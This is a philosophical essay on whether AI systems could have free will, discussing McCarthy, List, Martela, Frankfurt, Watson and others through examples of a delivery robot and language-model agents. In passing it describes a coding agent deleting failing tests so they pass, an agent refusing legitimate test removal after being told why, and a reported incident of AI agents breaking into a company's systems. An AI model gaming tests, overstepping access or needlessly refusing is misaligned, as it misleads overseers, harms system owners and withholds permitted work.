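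A well-designed task can also narrow the possibilities. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed one for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf, and the prize then bounces off six baffles and lands with the ape or with a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape can follow the bounces in its head. That seems fair for an ape, but a neural network might pass by finding a statistical shortcut that works for all 64 arrangements.

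### "Can" in a planning program

It is easier to inspect how a program chooses than how a rat does, and McCarthy used programs to work out what it means for an agent to have an option. His *Free Will, Even for Robots* (McCarthy, 2000) starts from a four-year-old's remark, "I can, but I won't". McCarthy wanted robots to be able to represent that they can do something but won't.

McCarthy explains "can" with an example of three simple machines that follow fixed rules and send one another signals, which are never negative. The second machine holds a number that starts at 0. At each tick, it adds whatever the first machine sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. At the first tick, the first machine sends 2 and the third sends 0, so the number goes from 0 to 2, and it never goes down again. On McCarthy's definition, a machine can bring about a result if replacing its output with some other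 signal would bring it about. Replacing the first machine's output with a signal of 1 would have set the number to 1, so the first machine can set the number to 1 but won't. The third machine can't, because the first would still send 2 and no signal from the third could lower the total.

In this sense, what a machine can do depends on its position among other things and not on the rules that determine what it will do. What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves to his muscles, he cannot, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy imagined cutting further in, between an "organ of will" and the rest of the brain. Then the man cannot phone the president's private line, because he doesn't know the number. If we continue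 inwards, we reach a sense in which he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy thought several of these senses were useful and that it was a mistake to look for a single best one.

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes a program that chooses between actions. One part lists the available actions and works out what each would lead to, using a theory that leaves open which action will occur. Another part picks the action with the preferred result. The program as a whole is deterministic even though it uses a nondeterministic theory.

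The delivery robot can show how this works if it has a third route, a ferry. The robot is at the depot on the same wet morning, with three branches to search:

| Route | What the forward model predicts | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes if it stays open (0.5), 30 if it closes (0.5) | 20 minutes |
| Tunnel | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Ferry | 8 minutes if it sails on time (0.75), 28 if it is late (0.25) | 13 minutes |

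The program supposes that it takes the bridge and predicts 20 minutes. It then does the same for the tunnel, which is better, and the ferry, which is better still. It outputs "ferry". Given the program and its data that morning, no other output was possible.

Because the program is deterministic, two of the three branches will never happen. But an engineer can't save computing time by deleting them, because she would first have to compare the three times to find out which two they are, and that comparison is the work she wants to avoid.

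In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about planning programs in general. A simple planner keeps a growing list of the states it knows how to reach. It has to count its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks the human sense of being able to do something is how running such a procedure feels from the inside. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that all their actions but one are impossible, which seems to contradict their experience of having options. On his view, the options belong to the planner's map of the world, and a deterministic world can contain a planner with such a map.

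Yudkowsky gives the example of a man on a cliff who has no wish to die. The man could jump, in the sense that he would go over the edge if he chose to, even though it may be physically impossible that he will choose to. Yudkowsky warns that this sense of "could" is easily confused with the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability and not something the speaker can choose to do.

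A planner can rule out some actions early. If a fourth road takes 25 minutes even in perfect conditions, the program can drop it once it has a figure of 14 minutes for the tunnel. McCarthy suggested that the actions left after this kind of pruning are often what people mean by the things they can do. This would explain why someone who has discarded an idea says that she could do it, but really can't.

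On McCarthy's account, whether a system has options depends on how it works inside. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead has options, but one that makes exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. He ascribed "simple deterministic free will" to chess programs that look ahead, and suspected that almost no animal behaviour qualifies. What he defined is close to deliberation and is less than the name "free will" suggests, because he set praise and blame aside as needing further structure.

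If the robot's program and data yield "ferry", then supposing that they yield "tunnel" is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5, and it is unclear what would follow. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. The robot avoids the problem because its forward model treats the action as an input from outside, much as McCarthy did when he disconnected the machine's output. An agent that reasoned about its own source code could not avoid it so easily. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that a decision theory Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares needs an account of counterpossibles, and that its developers admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

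### Predicting one's own choice

A robot with a good forward model might try to predict which route it will take without comparing the routes. Call its prediction p, and let f(p) be the route it takes after making that prediction. The prediction is correct if f(p) = p.

Suppose a robot must choose between a tunnel and a ferry. If it does whatever it predicts it will do, either prediction will be correct, so predicting doesn't help it choose. If an engineer instead programs it to do the opposite of what it predicts, neither prediction will be correct. An ordinary robot takes the ferry whatever it predicts, so only one prediction is correct. But unless it has a shortcut, it has to compare the routes to find that prediction, and by then it has already made its choice.

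The contrary robot is deterministic. An engineer with a copy of its program and a faster computer can predict everything it does, as long as she doesn't tell the robot her predictions. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael has used such devices to argue that determinism does not guarantee that a predictor inside the world can correctly tell a system what it will do. Ismael is right, but the ability to defy a prediction is a poor test of free will, because a lamp has it too if it is wired to turn on whenever someone enters the prediction "off".

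In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argued that decision-makers that reason about their own reasoning cannot in general know beforehand what they will decide, even if they are deterministic. He based this on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Lloyd proposed testing, roughly, whether a system decides by reasoning about its own reasoning, can model itself, and can predict its own decisions. A system that can do the first two but not the third will tend to believe that it has free will. Lloyd did not offer the test as proof that this belief is true.

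Turing's theorem has little bearing on a robot choosing among three routes, because its program always finishes. The more practical obstacle is time, since running a complete simulation of itself would take the robot at least as long as deciding. It could use a shortcut, such as a record that it took the ferry on nine of the last ten wet mornings, but that would give it only a probability, which would be of little use if the timetable had just changed.

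Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, drew the stronger conclusion that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person deciding between options should not assign them any probabilities. One argument for this uses bets. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that she will take the tunnel, and someone offers her a bet that she will. She can win by taking the tunnel, so the price she would pay for the bet shows how much she minds taking the tunnel rather than how confident she is that she will.

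Critics such as James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that this is a problem with using bets to measure belief, and that she may still have the belief. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit can know that she will probably fail. This reply seems right, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that someone who is already certain which option she will take, and treats the matter as closed, has nothing left to decide.

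Deliberation still has a point in a deterministic world, because the robot's comparison is one of the causes of what happens. If the robot reasoned that its route was fixed anyway and skipped the comparison, it would use its cached values and head for the bridge, and its expected trip would take 20 minutes instead of 13. Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, attributes a broader version of this idea to Ismael, who holds that laws of nature are patterns to which our actions contribute and that they don't force us to act as we do.

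### Is the openness only ignorance?

So far the robot's options seem open only because it hasn't finished computing. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this sense of "could" is empty. Someone who knows no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning where it must be, he might insist that it could still be elsewhere if it wanted to, but this only means Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different.

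Peter van Inwagen, a leading incompatibilist, argued more carefully in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that it is possible to do it and possible not to. In his example, a person in a room with two doors believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen thought that she cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, but at most about which door to try. If he is right, a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs, at least if determinism means that only one course of action is ever possible.

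Many compatibilists answer that a deliberator only needs her options to be epistemically open, which means that nothing she takes as settled rules any of them out. The case of the two doors is a problem for the simplest version of this answer. The woman doesn't know which door she will leave by, so both exits are open in this sense, but she still can't deliberate between them. In 2008 Derk Pereboom, who is sceptical about free will, proposed a further condition. She must also believe that if she judged one of the options best, she would carry it out because of that judgement. She lacks this belief about the doors, since she thinks one of them would stay shut whatever she decided.

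With this addition, the account seems to handle the example without requiring anyone to believe determinism is false. It also answers part of the complaint about Mars. The robot's options involve more than missing information, because there are true statements about what would happen if its program output "tunnel" or "ferry". As McCarthy argued, the robot's position in the world makes these statements true, and an engineer who knew in advance what the robot would do could accept all of them. The robot's route, unlike the path of Mars, also depends on a comparison of options. If the ferry's chance of sailing on time fell from 0.75 to 0.5, its expected time would rise to 18 minutes and the robot would take the tunnel.

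An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still deny that the robot was able to take the tunnel that morning, given the same program, forecast and timetable. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that making a choice does not require the physical possibility of having chosen differently, and one reader answered that this was a matter of definition. The reader has a point, because an account of how a deterministic system can deliberate explains why its options look open to it but does not settle whether free will requires more openness than that. List thinks an agent's alternatives can be real at the level at which we explain its behaviour, even if physics allows only one outcome, but that would not satisfy libertarians.

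## Free will as the best explanation of what a system does

List's idea that alternatives can be real at one level of explanation builds on Dennett's earlier account of what it takes for something to have beliefs and goals. Dennett's example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer. Someone who wants to predict its next move could take the physical stance, starting from the electrical state of every component and applying the laws of physics. She could take the design stance, reading the program and assuming that the machine will run it without faults. Or she could take the intentional stance and expect the move that a player who knows the rules and wants to win would make. Taking the intentional stance means explaining and predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex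 for anyone to predict from their circuits or their programs.

According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett first treated the choice of stance as a practical matter that did not depend on whether the machine really had beliefs. He later held that any system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. On that view, showing that the stance works on the chess computer settles whether the computer has beliefs.

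List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer. He therefore modifies the view, treating the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but it is not what makes her able to drive.

### A checklist for free will

List ascribes free will to a system if and only if it meets three conditions. First, it must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief here is just a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Second, the system must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. Third, it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions are difference-making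 causes of what it does.

Dennett did not always think that free will requires alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said of his stand against the Church that he could "do no other", and Dennett still considered it a free choice. List replies that Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List also argues that anyone who explains behaviour by goals already assumes alternatives. An economist who says that a shopper bought tea because she prefers it to coffee assumes that she could have bought either. Similarly, people who ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction want to know why it drove on instead of stopping.

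For causal control, List uses a test with two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both are true:

1. If the person did not have that mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

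Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention passes both parts of the test. The exact pattern of activity in her neurons fails the first part, because a slightly different pattern could have produced the same intention, and her arm would still have gone up.

The same test applies to the delivery robot. It chose the ferry because it wanted the shortest expected trip. If its goal had been to avoid any risk of a long delay, it would have taken the tunnel. With its actual goal, it would take the ferry again on similar mornings. So its goal made the difference, rather than the exact voltages in its chips. Only experiments can show whether the goals of trained systems make this kind of difference.

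The test is not very demanding on its own, because a thermostat's temperature setting also passes it. The heating would have stayed off with a much lower setting, and with the same setting the heating would come on again on a similarly cold day. If thermostats lack free will, they must fail one of the other two conditions.

### Open choices in a deterministic machine

List argues that a deterministic machine could have alternative possibilities. The argument depends on describing the machine at two levels. A microstate is a complete description of the machine at one moment, down to every bit in its memory. A macrostate is a coarser description, such as "deliberating", that fits many microstates. Suppose that the microstates s1 and s2 both count as "deliberating". Because the machine is deterministic, s1 always leads to act A and s2 always leads to act B. But the macrostate "deliberating"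 leads to A in some possible histories and to B in others, so both acts are possible at the coarse level.

In symbols, let T(s) be the microstate that follows s, and let M(s) be the macrostate to which s belongs. The coarse description is deterministic only if, for all microstates s and s′,

M(s) = M(s′) implies M(T(s)) = M(T(s′))

In the example, M(s1) and M(s2) are both "deliberating", but M(T(s1)) is A and M(T(s2)) is B, so the condition fails even though T is deterministic. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List illustrates this with a diagram of a system over six moments. None of its detailed histories branches, but the histories do branch once he groups neighbouring states. Conversely, if the details develop randomly but the randomness never affects which group the system ends up in, the coarse description is deterministic.

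A language model replying to a landlord fits the example well. The computer's microstate includes the current value in its pseudo-random number generator, which determines whether the reply continues with "accept" or "decline". A description that includes the text and the model's probabilities but not that value allows both replies.

### Whether this is more than missing detail

One objection is that the coarse description leaves both acts open only because it omits the detail that decides between them. List replies that he already assumes the microstate fixes what happens, and that this does not contradict a claim about macrostates. He also thinks we should accept our best theory of each level as a guide to that level. We accept that unemployment exists, for example, even though it is not a concept in quantum mechanics. We also can't be sure that there is a lowest level. List and Marcus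 Pivato described a hypothetical world with endless levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. It would make no sense to ask whether that world as a whole is deterministic.

These replies show that a coarse description can be true and leave several outcomes open. But describing a die as "tumbling" also leaves six outcomes open, and a die chooses nothing. List agrees that free will requires more than open outcomes. He says that openness at the level of agency means having more than one option, which differs from randomness and need not involve chance. He uses this distinction to answer the philosopher Al Mele, who worries that if everything in an agent's mind is compatible with both A and B, it is a matter of luck that she does A. In List's view, she is still in control if she endorses A, could have done B, and does A because of her intention.

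However, histories can fail to branch even when a system has several options. The delivery robot's goal is the shortest expected trip, and it estimates that the ferry will be quickest. As long as the robot works properly, every microstate that fits this description leads to the ferry, so the histories don't branch. They would branch if the description left out the robot's estimates, but those are its reasons for choosing the ferry.

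List accepts that free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency, and says that a deterministic psychology would refute his account. By that standard the robot seems to have no free will, while the language model comes closer to having it because of its number generator. This is a strange result for a theory on which the underlying mechanism is supposed to be irrelevant.

List would probably reply that decision theory specifies an agent's options separately from its preferences, so the robot has three options whatever it prefers. That seems right, but then the options do not come from the difference between s1 and s2. They look more like options in McCarthy's sense, since the robot would take the tunnel if its program output "tunnel". That is a conditional account, and List considers such accounts too weak.

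The philosopher Gideon Rosen asked whether our theories of behaviour need real options, or only options that the agent imagines. List replied that decision theorists distinguish the options an agent has from the ones she pays attention to. A tenant who never thinks of asking for a lower rent could still ask for one. This is a good answer to Rosen, but on McCarthy's account people also have options they never think of.

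### AlphaZero, Voyager and an imagined drone

In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023), the philosopher John Maier reached a similar conclusion about AI two years before List's paper. He holds that an agent has free will if it faces several options and makes choices among them that take effect. He asks for more than Dennett did, because he thinks decision theory must be a true model of the system, not only a useful one. It can be a useful model of a marionette or a drone, he says, although neither is an agent.

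Maier argues inductively that this is true of some AI systems. AlphaZero appears to consider several moves and choose one, as a person does, or as a dolphin does when choosing a route. We trust this appearance in the dolphin, and Maier finds no good argument against trusting it in AlphaZero. One objection is that AI systems only do what someone programmed them to do. He replies that this is true of a pocket calculator, but that AlphaZero relies on patterns it learned in training. If such learning counts as programming, then our brains are probably programmed too. He also notes that AlphaZero and ChatGPT can respond differently to the same input. This adds little to his case, because a language model does not seem to lose its options when an engineer turns off random sampling.

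In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, went further and argued that the only viable way to explain what two AI agents do is to suppose that each has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. One is Voyager, his main real example, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. The other is Spitenik, an assassin drone that he made up. In his abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reproduces, he describes agents like Voyager as combining a language model with memory, planning and execution units. They create goals for themselves, break them into plans and adjust their tactics to what happens. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he thinks his conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

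Spitenik is weak evidence that free will can be the best explanation of what a system does, because the person who made up the example decides both what Spitenik does and how well other explanations work. Voyager is a better example, although some of its behaviour has another explanation. It sets itself goals because its developers built it to do so. Its digging in a particular place at a particular moment is harder to explain without mentioning what it is trying to get.

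Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will". He contrasts it with "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes, and which he does not claim they have. List rejects the distinction because it could make functional free will sound like a lesser form of the real thing. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, so there is no physical kind. This follows from his view of levels, and anyone who doubts that view has a reason to keep the word "functional".

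Maier, List and Martela use similar tests but disagree about cases. Maier thinks AlphaZero plausibly has free will, while List denies that a chess computer does. Maier groups drones with marionettes, though he may have had remote-controlled drones in mind, and Martela thinks the drone he discusses is free. They disagree partly because "explains best" can mean several things. In a 2024 version of his paper, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to see a system as an agent with choices and control. The 2025 version requires only good explanatory reasons for seeing it that way, which is an easier test to meet.

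### Whether language models have beliefs

A language model must have something like beliefs to be an intentional agent in List's sense. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce likely sequences of words without understanding them. Critics also point out that a model may tell one user that a lease allows pets and another that it does not. If no stable internal state produces these answers, it is hard to say what the model believes.

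Inconsistent answers are not decisive, however. Because the program samples its answers, some users will get a "no" even if the model gives "yes" the same high probability every time and its internal state has not changed. It would be more worrying if the probabilities changed whenever someone rephrased the question.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), which List draws on, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that training a system only to predict tokens doesn't rule out its having beliefs. Training rewards whatever improves the predictions, and an accurate picture of the world might do that. For example, a model is more likely to continue a travel guide correctly if it internally represents how to get from Prague to Toronto. Humans presumably acquired beliefs similarly, as a by-product of pressures unrelated to truth as such. Levinstein and Herrmann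 conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied what language models represent about places, historical figures and news headlines. They found internal representations of space and time that held up when they changed the wording of the prompt, and individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" that reliably encoded coordinates. This counts against the idea that models contain only word statistics. It is weaker evidence of belief, because a belief also has to guide what the system does. A model could represent where Toronto is without using that information when it books a flight.

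### Chess programs and thermostats

List thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only if seeing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He thinks a chess program does not meet this condition, although it evaluates moves and picks the one it rates highest, and so might seem to have free will according to the checklist. His reason is that we can also describe the program by a rule that assigns to each board position the position that follows. A thermostat and the greenhouse controller have equally simple mechanical descriptions.

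This is convincing for the thermostat, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains why in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* by comparing it with an animal that seeks food. A single mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does, so nothing is gained by adding that it wants the room to be warm. The animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all these behaviours that is absent from the rest of what the animal does. But they are all ways of getting food, and someone who knows this can predict new ones.

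List makes a similar point with two taxi drivers. One takes him to Victoria Station, and a day later the other takes him to King's Cross. The journeys have very little in common physically, but we can easily say that both drivers understood where he wanted to go and intended to take him there. Likewise, an agent that repairs software may edit a file, search the web and delete a test, and the goal of getting the tests to pass connects these steps. Investigators already use such explanations. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on an incident in July in which AI agents had broken into a company's systems. It explained the incident mainly by what the agents were trying to find out.

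List's answer is weaker for chess. A rule leads from each position to the next, but nobody could write out a table of its moves for a strong program, and the shortest way to state the rule is that the program plays the move it rates highest. List admits in a footnote that an explanation which has to mention the program's objective may not have eliminated choice. He also says that a system would qualify if it were too complex to explain in any other way in practice, and Dennett described the best chess computers in those terms in 1971. By List's own standard, then, the case for AlphaZero having free will is stronger than he suggests. He could concede this without changing his view much, because he thinks free will may come in degrees, and a program that can only choose chess moves would have very little of it.

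### Systems that wait for a prompt

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who writes about robots, argued in 2018 that we should not think of machines as acting on their own, because humans start, supervise and manage what they do. He preferred to speak of collaborations between humans and robots. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it does nothing the rest of the time, much as an animal's agency is dormant while it hibernates. He also thinks systems need not spend most of their time waiting, and imagines a military drone that watches a coastline over a long period and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance.

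Tests of real AI systems now give better evidence on this point than an imaginary drone does. METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks do not measure such long horizons reliably. A system that completes a task of that length has to make many choices in a row without a new instruction for each, so some AI systems now do more than give one answer and stop.

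The time horizon measures how much human work a task would take, not how long the system runs or who chose the task. If a person typed the instruction, Nyholm can still say that a person initiated the work. But an employee who spends two days on a job her manager gave her did not initiate the work in that sense either, and she clearly makes choices along the way. The objection therefore counts against calling such systems self-starting, but much less against saying that they choose.

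### How far agency depends on the explainer

If a system is an agent because we can best explain it as one, its agency seems to depend on us. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) develops this worry about attempts to measure goals. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such measure, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal.

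Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry. All these hypotheses predict the same path. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a certain model fits the system. Several intentional descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents instead of measuring goals.

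An experimenter could rule out some of the descriptions by putting white cheese in one corner and a yellow sponge in another. She could never rule out all of them, but the same is true of people. The woman who signed the rental contract may have wanted that flat, a shorter journey to work or some distance from her parents, and nobody infers that she had no goal. The worry is more serious for causal control, because List's test depends on what would have happened without a particular mental state, and we can't work that out until we know which state is meant. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test because it wants the tests to pass might stop if the user promised to ignore the tests, while an agent that wants to look competent might not.

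Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But these networks, like the digit reader, only sorted data points, and their "goals" were just the tasks they had learned, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan and use tools.

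Dennett answered the charge that the pattern is only in the observer's mind. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares a Martian who charts people's movements physically with an Earthling who predicts them from what people believe and want. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. The Martian has all the physical facts but misses a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

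List's driving-licence comparison gives him another answer. If better tools one day let engineers explain a language-model agent without mentioning goals, that alone would not stop it being an agent, just as a driver doesn't forget how to drive when her licence expires. We would only have lost one piece of evidence. But we know what driving ability is apart from the licence, and we can test it on the road. If agency is also more than explanatory success, List needs to say what in the system the success is evidence of. His definitions of belief and desire as representations are a start, but they make the verdict depend on what happens inside the machine, and we may not be able to infer that from how well we can explain its behaviour from outside.

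### Autonomy and responsibility

Two researchers at Sharif University of Technology accuse List of mistaking functional autonomy for the free will that responsibility requires. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguish three levels. A system at the first level pursues fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. At the second, it can also revise its ultimate goals in light of values, which they think requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. At the third, it is also sensitive to norms and can answer for its actions. They place all current AI systems at the first level and warn that if people call such systems free, developers will say the system made the decision, not them.

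If the criticism is that List confuses free will with responsibility, it is mistaken, because he explicitly separates the two. He regards free will as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will and that companies have it too, so having free will in his sense does not automatically make something blameworthy. The critics also say that he rejects emergence, but he describes free will as an emergent phenomenon.

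The worry about developers would remain even without that misreading. According to Aalto University, Martela's findings mean that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, a claim that a company might use to avoid liability. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela was more careful. He compared an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible for training it or keeping it away from children. In the same way, he said, the developer of a drone is mainly responsible for what it does. If he is right, a developer cannot escape blame just by showing that the system made a choice.

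The critics' second level is a more serious challenge to List, because his three conditions don't require a system to be able to question its own goals. A system could represent the world accurately, have several courses of action open to it and act because of what it wants, yet still be unable to ask whether what it wants is worth wanting.

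## Free will as self-governance and responsiveness to reasons

Some compatibilists think that the ability to question one's own goals distinguishes free agents from other agents. The best known is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), he accepts that animals have desires and make choices, and that some appear to deliberate, but he thinks animals lack the capacity to want to be moved by one desire and not by another.

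### Wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is about a first-order one. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want to act on that desire. If someone wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt says she has a second-order volition. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and his examples are animals and very young children.

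Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants to act on that desire instead of the craving. He never manages to, so his will is not free. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free either, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on.

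Frankfurt says that if someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick two switches at the same moment when either switch would have turned on the light. On this view, the developer of Martela's drone could be fully responsible for what it does even if the drone were too.

The delivery robot is a wanton because it never considers whether to care so much about time. It does compare the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry, but Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants.

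It is harder to say what a second-order volition would be in a machine. The coding agent that tends to delete failing tests would have to represent this tendency as its own and have a further state that favours acting on a different one. That state need not always determine what the agent does, since the unwilling addict's doesn't, but it must have some effect, as his does when he struggles against the craving. If the agent writes that it does not want to be a system that cheats, but would have treated the test the same way without writing this, it only imitates a second-order volition. A filter that blocks the delete command changes what the agent does, but it isn't a second-order volition either, because it represents commands and not the agent's motives.

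The philosopher Gary Watson raised a serious problem for this account in *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975). A second-order volition is just one more desire, so he asks why it should represent what the agent wants any more than her other desires do. Someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt had said that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson replies that this only forbids further questions, which is arbitrary.

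The objection is easy to see in a machine. An engineer could give the delivery robot a second controller that raises or lowers the importance of speed to keep complaints down. The robot would then have a state about which of its goals should prevail. But this state is only another goal, to limit complaints, and it would be strange if adding it gave the robot free will.

### Valuing and desiring

Watson thinks what matters is whether a motive comes from judging that something is worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet even though he sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

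Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that lead to her overall judgements about what to do, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. A free agent can turn her values into action. A kleptomaniac is not free when he steals, because his desire to steal operates independently of his judgement. Watson adds that such desires might arise randomly, so determinism isn't what makes the theft unfree.

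People can express an attitude in the language of values even when it isn't one of their values. Watson describes someone who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong and still feels averse to it, although he sees no justification for staying married. His aversion comes only from his upbringing.

The delivery robot has only one source of motivation, so it can't act against its values. Watson says the same of God, as traditionally conceived, and of animals. God's only motive is his judgement of what is good, while animals have only appetite and perhaps passion. The robot is closer to the animals, since it never judges short trips to be good. To be a free agent in Watson's sense, a machine would need to judge which actions are worth doing, and those judgements would need to be able to override its other tendencies, such as habits from training.

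A language-model agent can appear to meet this description. For example, it may tell a user that deleting a failing test is wrong, then delete one an hour later. It may have acted against its own judgement, or its reply may not have expressed a judgement at all. According to Watson, an alleged value that never inclines an agent to act isn't one of the agent's values. To decide between the two explanations, experimenters could therefore look for tasks in which the judgement affects the agent's actions.

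Even if they found some, training might have produced both the disapproving words and a reluctance to delete tests without any judgement behind them, as in the divorce example. It helps to check whether the reluctance disappears when the reason for it does. If the user explains that the test covers a feature she has removed, and the agent still refuses to delete the test, it seems to have a habit instead of a value.

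### Plans and policies

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, studies how an agent governs itself over time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions are more than strong desires because they form parts of plans. For example, a woman who has decided to move house in June stops weighing whether to move unless something important changes. She looks for a van and turns down a holiday in the week of the move.

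Bratman later added policies, which are intentions about a whole class of situations. Some of them concern what to count as a reason. For example, a man may have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge when he decides how to treat a colleague, even if the wish remains strong. Bratman thinks that such a policy represents the man's own standpoint because it connects his decisions at different times and makes them parts of one life. An ordinary desire doesn't connect decisions in this way, so Bratman has an answer to the question Watson put to Frankfurt. The account also covers choices that a person's values leave open, as when someone who thinks two careers equally good settles on one and then organises her life around it.

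Many AI agents write plans, but on this account a written plan is a real plan only if it guides what the agent does. An engineer could test this by secretly altering one step in the plan file and seeing whether the agent's actions change to match. She could also test whether the agent ignores a tempting but trivial distraction and reconsiders its plan when given a good reason, as a planning agent should. If the agent would have acted the same way with an empty plan file, it only imitates planning.

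Bratman's account explains how a policy can organise an agent's behaviour better than it explains whose policy it is. Suppose an agent's notes include the policy "Do not change a correct answer because the user sounds annoyed." The policy governs the agent if the note reduces the influence of annoyance on its later answers. But the note would have had the same effect if a user had typed it into the file.

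### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a compatibilist theory that depends more on how the process behind an action would have responded to different reasons than on how the agent's motives are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among compatibilists who deny any connection between the freedom to do otherwise and morally responsible agency.

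In 1969, Frankfurt had given a reason to deny this. In his examples, as Greenspan describes them, a person acts on a decision made "for reasons of his own", although other causes he is unaware of would have had the same effect anyway. Suppose an engineer hides a switch in the delivery robot that will send it to the ferry if it is about to choose the tunnel. The robot compares the routes and chooses the ferry as usual, so the switch never operates. The robot could not have taken the tunnel, but the switch had nothing to do with its choice. Fischer and Ravizza would therefore ignore the switch and ask how the mechanism that did operate, the comparison of routes, would respond if the reasons were different.

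They divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. They call the responsiveness they require "moderate" because it demands much more receptivity than reactivity.

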